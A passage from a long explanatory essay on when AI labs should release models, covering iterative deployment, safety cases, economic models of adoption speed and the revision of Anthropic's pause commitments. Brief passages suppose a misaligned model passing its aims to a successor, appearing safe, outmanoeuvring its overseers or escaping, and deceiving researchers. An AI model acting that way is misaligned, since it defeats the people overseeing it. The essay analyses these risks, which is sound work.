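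The essay's argument starts with lab staff using a model to build a stronger successor, with the model doing more and more of the work. If the model is misaligned, or loyal to a few people, it can pass those aims on to the successor. By the time the lab decides whether to release a successor capable of taking over, the decision may come too late. The successor might appear safe, outmanoeuvre the people who want to withhold it, or escape. Someone might also steal its weights, and competitors would be pressing the lab to release it. A long delay also leaves the strongest AI in few hands and keeps the public from understanding what it can do. The essay argues that sharing the model with selected partners misses most of the benefits of a public release.

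The main objection is misuse by people, and the essay's conclusion about it differs for each period. The essay suggests that the medium and long term together might mean roughly one to five years.

| Period | Effect of delaying public release on misuse | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Near term | Good | Delay probably lowers the immediate risk from the first models that could enable a catastrophe |
| Medium term | Unclear | Release helps people understand the risks and equips more defenders, but it also helps attackers |
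| Long term | Likely bad, but not conclusively | If the worst dangers come from technologies that future superintelligences develop, society's general handling of AI may matter more than any specific defence |

The essay also considers keeping public models permanently well behind private ones, so that defenders with private access stay ahead. This might be the best strategy against misuse for some years, but it would be expensive and need discipline. If public models later jumped forward, society might be less prepared than after a series of small releases.

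The author calls these views tentative and says they "could easily change" their mind. The verdict on Mythos depends on the judgement that models at its level pose little catastrophic risk, and the wider argument assumes that public awareness would lead to useful action. If awareness mainly attracted more investment, early release would look much worse. The argument also doesn't support releasing early while developing at full speed if a lab could slow down instead. In a footnote, the author says that a lab with a model nearly able to automate AI research should release it to the public before using it for that research.

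In a working paper, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) arrives at almost the opposite schedule. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because he also weighs the interests of people who would be harmed by waiting. Under many of the assumptions he tried, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, although he warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

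### The dispute over continuous progress

OpenAI's argument for learning from the current model assumes that the next one will resemble it. Mowshowitz doubts this has always been true even of OpenAI's own models, because he thinks GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and o1, its first reasoning model, may each have been a jump. He expects the most important jumps to come later. If a person has to check an AI system's work, the system can go only as fast as that person. Removing the last check could make the system far more useful even if its underlying skill has barely changed, but nobody would catch its mistakes.

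Mowshowitz also expects safeguards to fail together. OpenAI uses several layers of protection, reasoning that all of them would have to fail for a serious incident to happen. He replies that the skills that get a model past one layer would mostly get it past the others. Wildavsky's theory has the same weakness because, as Short stressed, backups reduce risk only if they fail independently.

MIRI is a research institute that warns of human extinction from superintelligence. Its single-author *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* objects to what OpenAI infers from the word "continuous". In AI forecasting, progress is continuous if it follows the existing trend, even if that trend is extremely fast. OpenAI expects AGI to make the world more different from today's than today's is from that of the 1500s, with the transformation beginning within a few years. People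 could predict such a change perfectly and still have no time to adapt. The AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that progress will be smooth, because it expects AI that improves AI to cause a profound jump in capabilities.

Supporters of early release can reasonably reply that if progress does jump, laboratory tests of today's model also become a worse guide to tomorrow's, so withholding a model helps only if the lab uses the time to learn something. And even if a lab has to get the first truly dangerous model right on the first try, it can still learn from weaker ones. Mowshowitz, who supports early release for now, adds that labs can experiment more aggressively in closed deployments, where they have better options if something goes wrong. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, which takes up Wentworth's challenge, explores whether careful iteration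 could turn a mostly controlled AI into one that fully accepts human correction, but its author still thinks that trying to build such a superintelligence would be reckless. Experience with current models is therefore useful, but a lab needs separate evidence that it will carry over to the next one.

### The charge that early release speeds up a race

Early release also helps rivals, who can distil the model or use it for their own research. In 2023 OpenAI itself listed "accelerating an unsafe race" among the possible harms of deployment. Mowshowitz adds that a habit of releasing models as soon as they are ready affects other labs' decisions, and that the impression of who is ahead also affects them. He thinks the exact timing of the Chinese company DeepSeek's r1 release mattered so much because of that impression.

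*Beware delaying public deployment* calls this acceleration plausibly the biggest downside of public release, because it brings powerful AI closer and shrinks the leading lab's advantage. Its author still guesses that the benefits are larger, and suggests that labs could block people from using their models for frontier AI research, as Anthropic has begun trying to do. Withholding a model doesn't stop the race, since the lab can still use the model to build the next one, and rivals can learn what is possible just from hearing it announced.

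These replies are in some tension with the claim about power. If a released model helps a rival catch up, the leading lab becomes less dominant, which supporters of wide access should welcome. But the leader also has less time to stop and fix a problem before someone overtakes it. The lab can protect that time by blocking outsiders from using the model for AI research, but then it keeps one of the model's most powerful uses for itself.

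## What is the argument for waiting until safety is shown?

The argument for caution starts from the fact that a lab can't correct some mistakes. Its supporters also put the burden of proof on the company that wants to release a model rather than on the company's critics.

### Harm that nobody can undo

In July 2025 Altman postponed the release of an open-weight language model that OpenAI had planned to publish in about a week. The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) reports that he wanted more safety tests and a further review of "high-risk areas", and that he didn't know how long this would take. His colleague Aidan Clark explained, "This one can't be deprecated." Deprecating a model means retiring it, which a lab can't do once people have downloaded the weights.

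OpenAI, the company that argues hardest for iterative deployment, waited at the one step where it couldn't iterate. The wait was short, and the release went ahead in August. Altman said OpenAI wanted to do more checks and didn't report any fault, so the delay is good evidence of how OpenAI treats irreversible steps but poor evidence of how many problems extra testing catches.

Hosted models can also do permanent harm, for example by helping someone make a pathogen. Some damage develops slowly as people get used to relying on a technology. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, the economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) give the example of chatbots in secondary education, which schools might be unable to remove even after it became clear that pupils were learning less.

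Waiting is valuable in these cases because a lab can release a withheld model later but can't take back weights it has published. This holds only if the lab can also end the wait, which isn't guaranteed. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom warns that a moratorium that governments present as brief could become permanent.

### Who has to prove what

Software companies usually ship a product and fix it later, whereas drug companies must show regulators that a product is safe before selling it. Supporters of caution want developers of the most capable AI models to work as drug companies do. An open letter of March 2023 called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and for safety protocols that would make such systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The economist Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial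 Intelligence Adoption*, quotes this passage as a demand for regulation before the fact. Criminal law uses the same standard to protect the accused, but the letter uses it to protect the public by placing the burden of proof on developers.

It makes sense for the developer to carry this burden because it knows the model best and decides who may test it. It also earns money from the release, while other people bear much of the harm. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, firms that count only part of the damage they cause start using a risky technology earlier than is best for society. The technology may also spread in the wrong order. Mass disinformation, for example, might be disastrous for a democracy but profitable for a social media company, which would then have little reason to wait.

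But someone still has to decide how much proof is enough. Taken literally, a standard of "beyond a reasonable doubt" would block almost any general-purpose model, since nobody can test every use people will find for it. A lower standard is workable but leaves room for judgement, and the lab usually makes that judgement itself.

### What a safety case contains

The usual proposal is that a developer should have to produce a safety case. In it, the developer identifies the hazards, estimates the risk from each, explains how it has reduced that risk, and sets out the evidence. The developer must also explain why the evidence shows that the system is safe enough. Engineers often draw this as a diagram, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to the British nuclear industry, which formally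 introduced it in 1965. Makers of cars, medical systems and high-rise buildings now use it too.

Suppose a lab wants to offer a hosted model to the public, and one hazard is that a novice could use it to make a biological weapon. The lab might claim that its classifiers block such requests, and cite 200 hours in which hired experts failed to get past them. Those hours are evidence, but the lab still has to argue that 200 hours is enough, that the experts tried as hard as a real attacker would, and that the result will hold after the next update. A critic can then challenge a specific step in the argument, which is harder to do with a long list of test scores.

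Anthropic and Google DeepMind both refer to safety cases in their frameworks, and the UK's AI Security Institute started a research programme on them in 2024. Feakins and colleagues, who come from the older field of safety engineering, think most of the AI work uses the name without enough of the method. They argue that an aerospace system is safe to use because engineers made decisions throughout its development that reduced the chance of harm. Testing, such as checking what happens when a bird hits a propeller, is only one step among many. AI safety cases tend to begin once the model is finished, and to argue that it is safe because the developer looked for dangerous behaviour and found none.

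They also find gaps in the arguments themselves. One published template gives evidence for the claim that a model poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, but no argument connecting the two. They want developers to start the case before training, when they can still leave dangerous material out of the data or reject a design that would hide the model's reasoning. Developers would then keep revising it until they retire the model. Otherwise the case may become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise in approving what the company was going to do anyway. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar complaint about the wider field, finding that new safety practices for frontier AI often fit badly with established risk management and may undermine it, and that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their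 systems.

The criticism is fair, but AI labs probably can't copy aviation very closely. An engineer can calculate what a thicker propeller blade will do, but a lab that chooses its training data carefully may still not know how the finished model will behave, because researchers understand so little of what goes on inside it. A safety case begun earlier would record better decisions, but it would still rely heavily on tests of the finished model.

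### A worked example

Whether waiting is better depends on how bad the harm could be and how much the lab would learn in the meantime. Suppose a release yields benefits of 10 in each of two periods, and there is a 10% chance that the model has a hidden defect that will cause a one-time loss of L. Releasing now has an expected value of 20 − 0.1L. Waiting one period gives up 10 in benefits but lets testing catch and fix a share q of defects, so its expected value is 10 − 0.1(1 − q)L.

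Waiting is therefore better when the harm, L, exceeds 100/q. That threshold is about 167 if tests catch 60% of defects and 500 if they catch 20%. Adding more periods wouldn't change this, because waiting would still give up one period's benefits. The results below are for L = 200.

| Choice | Benefits | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Wait, with tests that catch 60% | 10 | 8 | 2 |
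| Wait, with tests that catch 20% | 10 | 16 | −6 |
| Limited release first, harm in proportion to use | 10.5 | 5 | 5.5 |
| Limited release first, full harm from any use | 10.5 | 20 | −9.5 |
| Never release | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With weak tests, waiting is worse than releasing at once, because the lab loses a period's benefits and then takes nearly the same risk. Waiting is also worse than never releasing unless L is below 100/(1 − q). With q = 0.6, waiting is the best of the three plans when L is between about 167 and 250, but with q = 0.2 it is never the best. A lab with weak tests and a very dangerous model should improve the tests or not release the model, because delay alone achieves little.

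A limited release does better than any of these. In the first period, the lab allows 5% of the model's eventual use, which finds 80% of defects. The trial yields a benefit of 0.5, and the general release yields 10. If harm grows in proportion to use, the trial has an expected harm of 1 and the defects it misses add another 4, so the net benefit is 5.5. This is the case for staged release, and it explains why many supporters of caution accept some release before they have full evidence.

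But this result assumes that harm grows with the number of users. That is roughly true of wrong medical answers, but a stolen model or an engineered pathogen might do its full damage after a single mistake among a handful of users. If any use triggers the full harm of 200, the trial has an expected harm of 20, and fixing the defect afterwards doesn't help. The limited release's total falls to −9.5, the worst in the table. With these numbers, the limited release beats waiting with good tests only if the defect would do less than about a quarter of its full harm during the trial. A lab can lower that share by choosing careful users, though they may also find fewer of the defects that an attacker would find.

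### What economists conclude about speed

The example takes the tests as given. Economists have built models of where the learning comes from, and this assumption largely decides their advice.

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the new technology. It may or may not have a disaster in store, and every quiet year makes the disaster less likely. Each sector of the economy can keep the old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster, but if the disaster comes, some sectors will be unable to switch back. If the new technology suits every sector equally well, a sector should switch when

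N − O > μλη [ O/(ρ − gₒ) + (δ − 1)N/(ρ − gₙ) ]

The left side is the immediate gain, the sector's output with the new technology (N) minus its output with the old (O). The right side is the expected loss, which combines the current probability of a disaster (μ), the yearly rate at which it would arrive (λ) and the chance of being stuck (η) with the value of what the sector would lose. δ is the damage as a multiple of the sector's output, ρ is the discount rate, and the two g's are the growth rates of the old and new technologies.

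In their example, the chance of a disaster starts at 20%, it would take 20 years on average to arrive, half the sectors using the technology would be stuck with it, and damages run from one to five times output. The old technology grows by 2% a year and the discount rate is 4%. The best pace of adoption reaches all sectors in about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and in almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%. The better technology should spread more slowly because they assume that its damage grows with its abilities. When damages are smaller than the benefits, the better technology should spread faster, although gradual adoption is still best.

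These figures are easy to read too much into because the example starts with a new technology that is no better than the old one. At first, nobody gains anything by switching. With the numbers for the slower-growing version, the formula gives no adoption for about 18 years, by which time the chance of a disaster has fallen to about 9%. An AI model that was already much more useful than the alternative would justify an earlier start. The economic model also describes how widely the whole economy uses a technology, which no single lab controls.

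Gans instead assumes, in a two-period model, that society finds out about harm by using AI, and that more use makes finding out more likely. He uses the term "lab learning" for the alternative, in which researchers can discover harm without any adoption. The table applies his model to invented numbers: a benefit of 10 per period from full use, a harm of 40 per period if AI turns out to be harmful, and a second period that counts 90% as much as the first.

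| Chance that AI is harmful | If nobody can learn | Learning by use, reversible | Learning by use, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Adopt fully | Adopt fully | Adopt about 69% at first |
| 26% | Don't adopt | Adopt fully | Adopt about 47% at first |
| 35% | Don't adopt | Adopt fully | Don't adopt |

If society can go back, even a technology that looks like a bad bet is worth trying, because people can drop it if harm appears. On these numbers, trying it is worthwhile up to about a 39% chance of harm, compared with 25% without learning. If society can't go back, an optimist should adopt the technology more slowly, and a mild pessimist should try some of it to learn more. If people could learn about the harm in the lab instead, adoption would teach them nothing extra, and irreversibility would only be a reason to delay.

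Gans thinks learning in the lab works well when a technology behaves the same way there as in the world, and less well when people change their behaviour in response to it, as pupils and social media users do. In Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, he recommends small experiments over a pause, while people can still limit the damage. This resembles the limited release in the worked example and depends on the same assumption that small experiments do small harm.

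The newest of these models allows for both kinds of learning. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, study a developer that can scale up a technology but never scale it back, and that cares too little about the harm or gains too much from success. They conclude that a regulator should set an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the developer may scale up by each date and changes as evidence comes in. The regulator doesn't need to know what the developer knows. A developer with private reasons to worry will go more slowly than the cap allows, which does society no net harm. They prove that this policy gives the best worst-case guarantee and is the only such policy the regulator would never have reason to abandon later. Their result supports staged release, provided someone other than the lab sets the pace.

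### Moving fast and then pausing

Bostrom counts the people who die during the wait, whom these models leave out. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could prevent many of those deaths by curing disease and ageing. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. Launching it would therefore raise their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%.

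The more useful version lets safety improve with time. If the initial risk of catastrophe is p and it shrinks at a continuous rate r, the best time to wait before launching is

t = (1/r) ln [ p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

where m₀ is the yearly death rate now (1/40) and m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). If the expression in brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch at once. With a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, the formula gives a wait of about eight months. If the risk halves every year, it gives about two and a half years. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, it gives no wait at all, because the delay would buy almost nothing. The worked example gave the same answer for weak tests.

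Bostrom then argues that safety work will go fastest just after the dangerous system exists, when researchers can study the system itself. He expects a burst of progress lasting weeks to months, about another year of fairly fast progress, and then a slowdown. He therefore favours reaching the capability quickly and pausing before full deployment, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". When he adds safety tests to his model, the best plan no longer has a fixed launch date. The developer launches soon if the system keeps passing and waits if it keeps failing. The tests help only if the people in charge let the results change their decision.

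Bostrom's conclusion depends heavily on whose interests he counts. He considers only people alive today, for whom extinction and death from old age are similar losses. Someone who also cares about future generations would accept a much longer delay to reduce the risk of extinction, and Bostrom acknowledges that his earlier work pointed that way. Among people alive today, the old and the sick should prefer an earlier launch than the young and healthy. Bostrom also assumes that researchers can safely study the finished system before releasing it, which is doubtful if it might escape or deceive them.

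The world's death toll is often a poor argument against delaying an ordinary release, because releasing a chatbot a month earlier wouldn't prevent that month's deaths. Delay can still do harm if the model would have helped doctors or let programmers repair software before an attack. A lab should weigh that harm, along with the chance that rivals overtake it in the meantime.

### Can anyone show safety before use?

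The most serious problem with waiting for evidence of safety is that such evidence may come only from use. Interviewing Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, in November 2025, Dwarkesh Patel said he couldn't think of another field of engineering in which people had made something safe mostly by thinking about it. Planes crash less often than they did decades ago, and bugs in Linux are harder to find, because people used these systems, noticed the failures and fixed them. If AI is similar, a lab that must prove safety before any use could never release anything.

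A supporter of caution can answer that aviation learned from crashes that killed hundreds of people at a time, and people were still around to build better planes. The comparison is weaker for an AI system whose first bad failure might leave no chance to learn from it. This reply strengthens the case against releasing a model without evidence that it is safe, but it doesn't supply that evidence. That leaves limited trials as the obvious compromise for harms that stay small when use is small.

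Sutskever was a good person to ask because he had founded a company on the opposite plan. He started Safe Superintelligence Inc. with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024 (Fortune, 2024). The company describes itself as a "straight-shot" lab with "one goal and one product", a safe superintelligence. It planned to sell nothing until it had built one, and to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. This plan is extremely cautious about release but not about the speed of development.

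When Patel asked whether that was still the plan, Sutskever answered "Maybe." He still saw merit in staying out of what he called the rat race, in which competition forces companies into difficult trade-offs. But he thought the plan might change, because superintelligence could take a long time to build and because it is useful for the world to see powerful AI. Over the previous year, he had come to "place more importance on AI being deployed incrementally and in advance", because he thinks people, including most AI researchers, can't imagine very powerful AI from descriptions. He also thinks governments and companies will take safety more seriously once they have seen it.

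He also said that even a straight shot would end in a gradual release, and that the only question was what came out first. He compares superintelligence to a very bright 15-year-old who still has to learn to be a programmer or a doctor, so deployment would itself involve trial and error, and a gradual release would be hard to avoid. A safety case could cover such a system as it was on the day of release, but the lab would also have to show that it would stay safe as it learned.

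## How have the labs' promises to pause changed since 2023?

In September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities, but it dropped that promise in February 2026. OpenAI still has rules against deploying dangerous models without adequate safeguards, but since April 2025 it has reserved the right to relax those rules if a rival releases such a model first.

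### Anthropic's promise and its exceptions

The first version of Anthropic's frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), relied on if-then commitments. If a model could do certain dangerous things, such as help make biological weapons, Anthropic had to have a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL), in place. Anthropic described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above mostly undefined, because the models that would need them were still several generations away.

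Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes the sentence in which Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling" of new models or delay deploying them if its ability to scale exceeded its ability to follow the safety procedures. Scaling means training more powerful models, so the promise covered development as well as release.

The only exception concerning other developers was very narrow, and a careless competitor was not enough to trigger it. Anthropic could loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI would help to stop it. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, quotes the exception in a footnote.

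In version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in October 2024, Anthropic said it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protections. If it did so, it would press the US government to regulate. As Williams and Freund point out, this made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle, although few readers seem to have noticed.

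Anthropic also loosened its testing rules. It replaced tests chosen in advance with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from the thresholds, and it extended the interval between full assessments from three months to six. On its policy updates page, Anthropic (2026) still lists the ways it fell short of the policy's first version. It had finished its latest evaluations three days late, and some of them lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full capabilities. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and concluded that it needed a more flexible policy and better tracking of its compliance.

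Two smaller revisions followed in 2025. In March, Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before it built models at the level below. In May, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. The standard already did not require protection against highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and Anthropic now excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. It reasoned that the biological threat came from many people getting past a model's safeguards, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than a theft, and that few employees could steal a model. This reasoning may be right, but Anthropic relaxed the standard in the same month that it first put ASL-3 into force and had to meet it.

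The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still opened by describing the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could do catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. Anthropic removed that wording nine months later.

| Version | If safeguards aren't ready | If rivals are less careful |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Pause scaling or delay deployment | Loosen restrictions only in an extreme emergency |
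| 2.0, October 2024 | The same | May lower safeguards if a rival reaches a threshold without equivalent ones |
| 2.1 and 2.2, March and May 2025 | The same, with less defined in advance and fewer insiders covered | The same as 2.0 |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No general promise to pause | Promises to delay only in two scenarios |
| 3.1 to 3.4, April to July 2026 | The same, but Anthropic states that it remains free to pause | The same as 3.0 |

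### What version 3.0 put in its place

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, dated 24 February 2026, was a complete rewrite. It separates the measures Anthropic plans to take whatever other companies do from those it thinks the whole industry would have to take to keep catastrophic risks low. Anthropic will argue for the industry-wide measures but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

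Anthropic's recommendations for the industry and its own plans differ most for the strongest models. It recommends that developers of AI that can automate research protect it from theft, even by top-tier states. Anthropic itself plans to carry out ambitious security research, log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for threats. For biological and chemical weapons, it promises to maintain at least its ASL-3 protections, so it didn't remove any safeguard already in use. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards and reserve the right to lower them, but now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if other companies do, or if it has a clear lead.

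Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. A large laboratory trial it supported also gave ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available before they finish. Second, governments had moved slowly and had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Third, some of the safeguards it expected to need were beyond any single company. For example, the research institute RAND considers its own highest security standard, meant to stop the most capable states, "currently not possible".

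The ambiguity explains why Anthropic's thresholds failed to persuade other companies and governments, but it is a poor reason to drop a pause commitment. When Anthropic couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, it applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution, and it could have kept doing so. The third reason is better, because promising safeguards that nobody can build amounts to promising to stop, although stopping in that situation was the purpose of the pause commitment in 2023. Anthropic deserves some credit for considering and rejecting another option, which was to define ASL-4 and ASL-5 so loosely that it could easily comply. It decided that this would go against the spirit of the policy.

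Anthropic added two kinds of publication. The first is a Risk Report, published every three to six months, which covers its released models and the more dangerous of its unreleased ones. In it, Anthropic explains whether it thinks the models' benefits justify their risks. If its case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, must approve the report. The second is a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of dated public goals that Anthropic says are not hard commitments.

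The Roadmap has had some effect. By April 2026 Anthropic had launched the security research it had promised. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company also met a harder goal in October, nearly three months early. It built an automated system to look for jailbreaks in its biological and chemical safeguards, aiming to find everything that participants in its reward programme could find. It had been only moderately confident of succeeding. But Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result itself, and missing the goal would not have required it to stop anything.

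The four updates since then have been smaller. Version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic may pause in circumstances the policy doesn't cover. Version 3.2 let the trust request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers, and version 3.3 revised the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. Version 3.4, of 8 July and still current in early December, requires Anthropic to disclose when it has redacted a public report. It also requires Anthropic to show the full text to at least 200 employees, instead of all regular staff.

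### The remaining promises to delay

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still contains two promises to delay development and deployment. Both concern "highly capable" models, those that cross its threshold for automating AI research. First, if Anthropic has such a model, or will soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it must make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed until it can do so or loses its lead. Second, if there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make the same argument, Anthropic must match their precautions before going ahead.

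A third promise, to adopt a rival's better safeguard if it costs no more than it cost the rival, doesn't require any delay.

This leaves out the situation in between, where several labs are close together and at least one of them is careless. Anthropic has no duty to delay in that situation, even if it considers the risks high. Of the three situations, this is probably the most dangerous and the most likely.

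The gap began to matter in practice in November. Anthropic considers the research threshold met if AI could replace all its research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI plausibly accounts for much of a doubling in the pace of progress and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. Doubling means making two years' progress in one, so if an ordinary year multiplied the effective scale of training by 9, a year at double the pace would multiply it by 81. The company may count a doubling it expects as well as one it has observed.

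*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors in a filing of 10 November that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on its current models. A day earlier, it had written that Claude Mythos 5.2 probably didn't meet the threshold by itself. The two statements are compatible, but outsiders can't check the forecasts behind the claim to investors because Anthropic has kept some of them secret.

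The determination wasn't a complete surprise, because METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although METR agreed that catastrophic risk from its models was low at that date. According to Zinner, METR calculated from the unredacted report that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, but most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic hadn't crossed the threshold by then.

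Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic would have had to pause if a model dramatically accelerated AI progress and the company lacked safeguards beyond ASL-3. Now, a finding that a model does this triggers the company's own security and monitoring plans and, if Anthropic heavily redacts a report on such a model, an outside review. The company said it was still evaluating the implications.

Twenty days later, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay its next model by six weeks. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company might extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the step as a pause in general release. Amodei called the decision proactive and didn't attribute it to any incident. Anthropic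 therefore paused without the old promise, but outsiders can't tell from its policy when it will pause again.

### The argument against pausing alone

Anthropic's main argument for version 3.0 of its policy is that risk depends on what every developer does. If one company stopped to build safeguards while the others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace. The careful company would fall behind and lose its ability to study the strongest models or influence how others build them. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". Anthropic acknowledged that this situation hadn't arisen at the time of the change, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

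The argument depends on how much good the careful lab does by staying in the race. Suppose that the less careful labs create a 10% risk of catastrophe by themselves, and that the careful lab would add 2 percentage points by continuing. If its research and example reduce the others' risk to 7%, the total is about 9% and it should continue. If they reduce it only to 9%, the total is about 11% and it should pause. The careful lab's progress could also make its rivals hurry. If that added 2 points of risk in the first case, the total would rise to about 11% and pausing would be safer.

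Anthropic hasn't published figures like these, and they would be hard for anyone to estimate. This is a serious weakness because any lab could make the same argument. Each can see itself as the careful company and the others as the reason it can't stop. Mowshowitz expects this argument to become a nearly universal excuse for continuing whenever stopping would be expensive.

The argument also leaves out how a pause could influence others. Williams and Freund point out that pausing would credibly signal that the company takes the danger seriously, and might prompt governments or other labs to act. If the company instead found unacceptable risk in a Risk Report and then justified deployment anyway, the report would not have the same effect.

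How much a lab loses by pausing also depends on how long the pause lasts. Both leading labs paused some of their training on their own in the second half of 2026, and both remained among the leaders. Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7% at the market open after its announcement, according to Nolan. Investors may have been reacting to something else, and a six-week pause is far shorter than the open-ended one that the old policy could have required. Still, pausing alone has been easier than the argument suggests, at least for a few weeks.

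In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive still calls a general pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This is a promise of a kind, but the trigger has shifted since 2023 from a missing safeguard to a change of mind among the company's leaders.

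### Whether Anthropic broke its word

Holden Karnofsky, who wasn't at Anthropic when it made the original commitments, led the development of version 3.0. In a personal defence of the rewrite, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he writes that the company could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He concedes that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast". According to Mowshowitz, Karnofsky now thinks binding promises are a mistake in this field, because companies know too little to choose them well and will regret some of them.

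Anthropic's staff often described the policy as if it had no exceptions, though Karnofsky is right that the exceptions were in the text. Mowshowitz quotes Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, telling a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear" and that it was hard to take the critic's other arguments seriously. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalls employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Some said Anthropic was ready to pause if it couldn't protect its models from state-backed hackers.

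Another employee, Drake Thomas, accepts much of the criticism. He thinks version 3.0 is the better policy, but agrees that the first version and many colleagues' statements gave "a much more ironclad view" of the commitments than was justified, and that this showed poor judgement. He also says staff could read early discussions of something like version 3.0 in January 2025. Four months later, Anthropic published version 2.2, with its "public commitment" opening. Companies discuss many drafts they never adopt, so this doesn't prove bad faith, but people outside the company were still relying on the promise while people inside were already thinking of replacing it.

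Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic benefited from the promise before changing it. The promise helped the company recruit people who worried about AI, answer critics and argue for voluntary rules when governments might have considered stricter ones. He compares it with an earlier belief, which he shared, that Anthropic wouldn't advance the frontier of AI capabilities. He doesn't think Anthropic should have kept the promise whatever the consequences, and he thanks the company for admitting the change in advance rather than quietly rewriting the policy just before a release. But he concludes that from this point there are only "statements of intent" and no commitments.

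Williams and Freund also reacted badly at first but later warmed to the new version. They thought Anthropic had three options if it couldn't build the required safeguards. It could pause and fall behind. It could keep the promise and use the exception for rivals, which would tempt it to understate how much risk it was adding. Or it could drop the promise openly and publish more about its risks. They preferred the third option, and had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They still worried that it would be "grading its own homework" and that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the extra transparency.

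Williams and Freund's three options leave out a smaller promise that Anthropic could have kept, such as a fixed two-month pause at a threshold or a public board vote before going on. They suggest something similar when they call for board approval above a certain level of capability and a minimum budget for the Roadmap. Such a promise would have addressed the fear of falling far behind and still given outsiders something to hold the company to.

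They also argued that a company that blames a collective problem should push harder for regulation to solve it. Anthropic has since moved in that direction. In his November essay, Amodei proposes laws that would slow the use of AI to build its successors. The company also plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of development, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

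The new policy may also have made Anthropic more candid. Under the old one, admitting that a model had crossed a high threshold could have forced the company to pause, which gave it a reason not to. In November it announced, before it had to, that it had met its research threshold. This is what we would expect from Williams and Freund's reasoning, though the announcement was easier to make because meeting the threshold had so few consequences.

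### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

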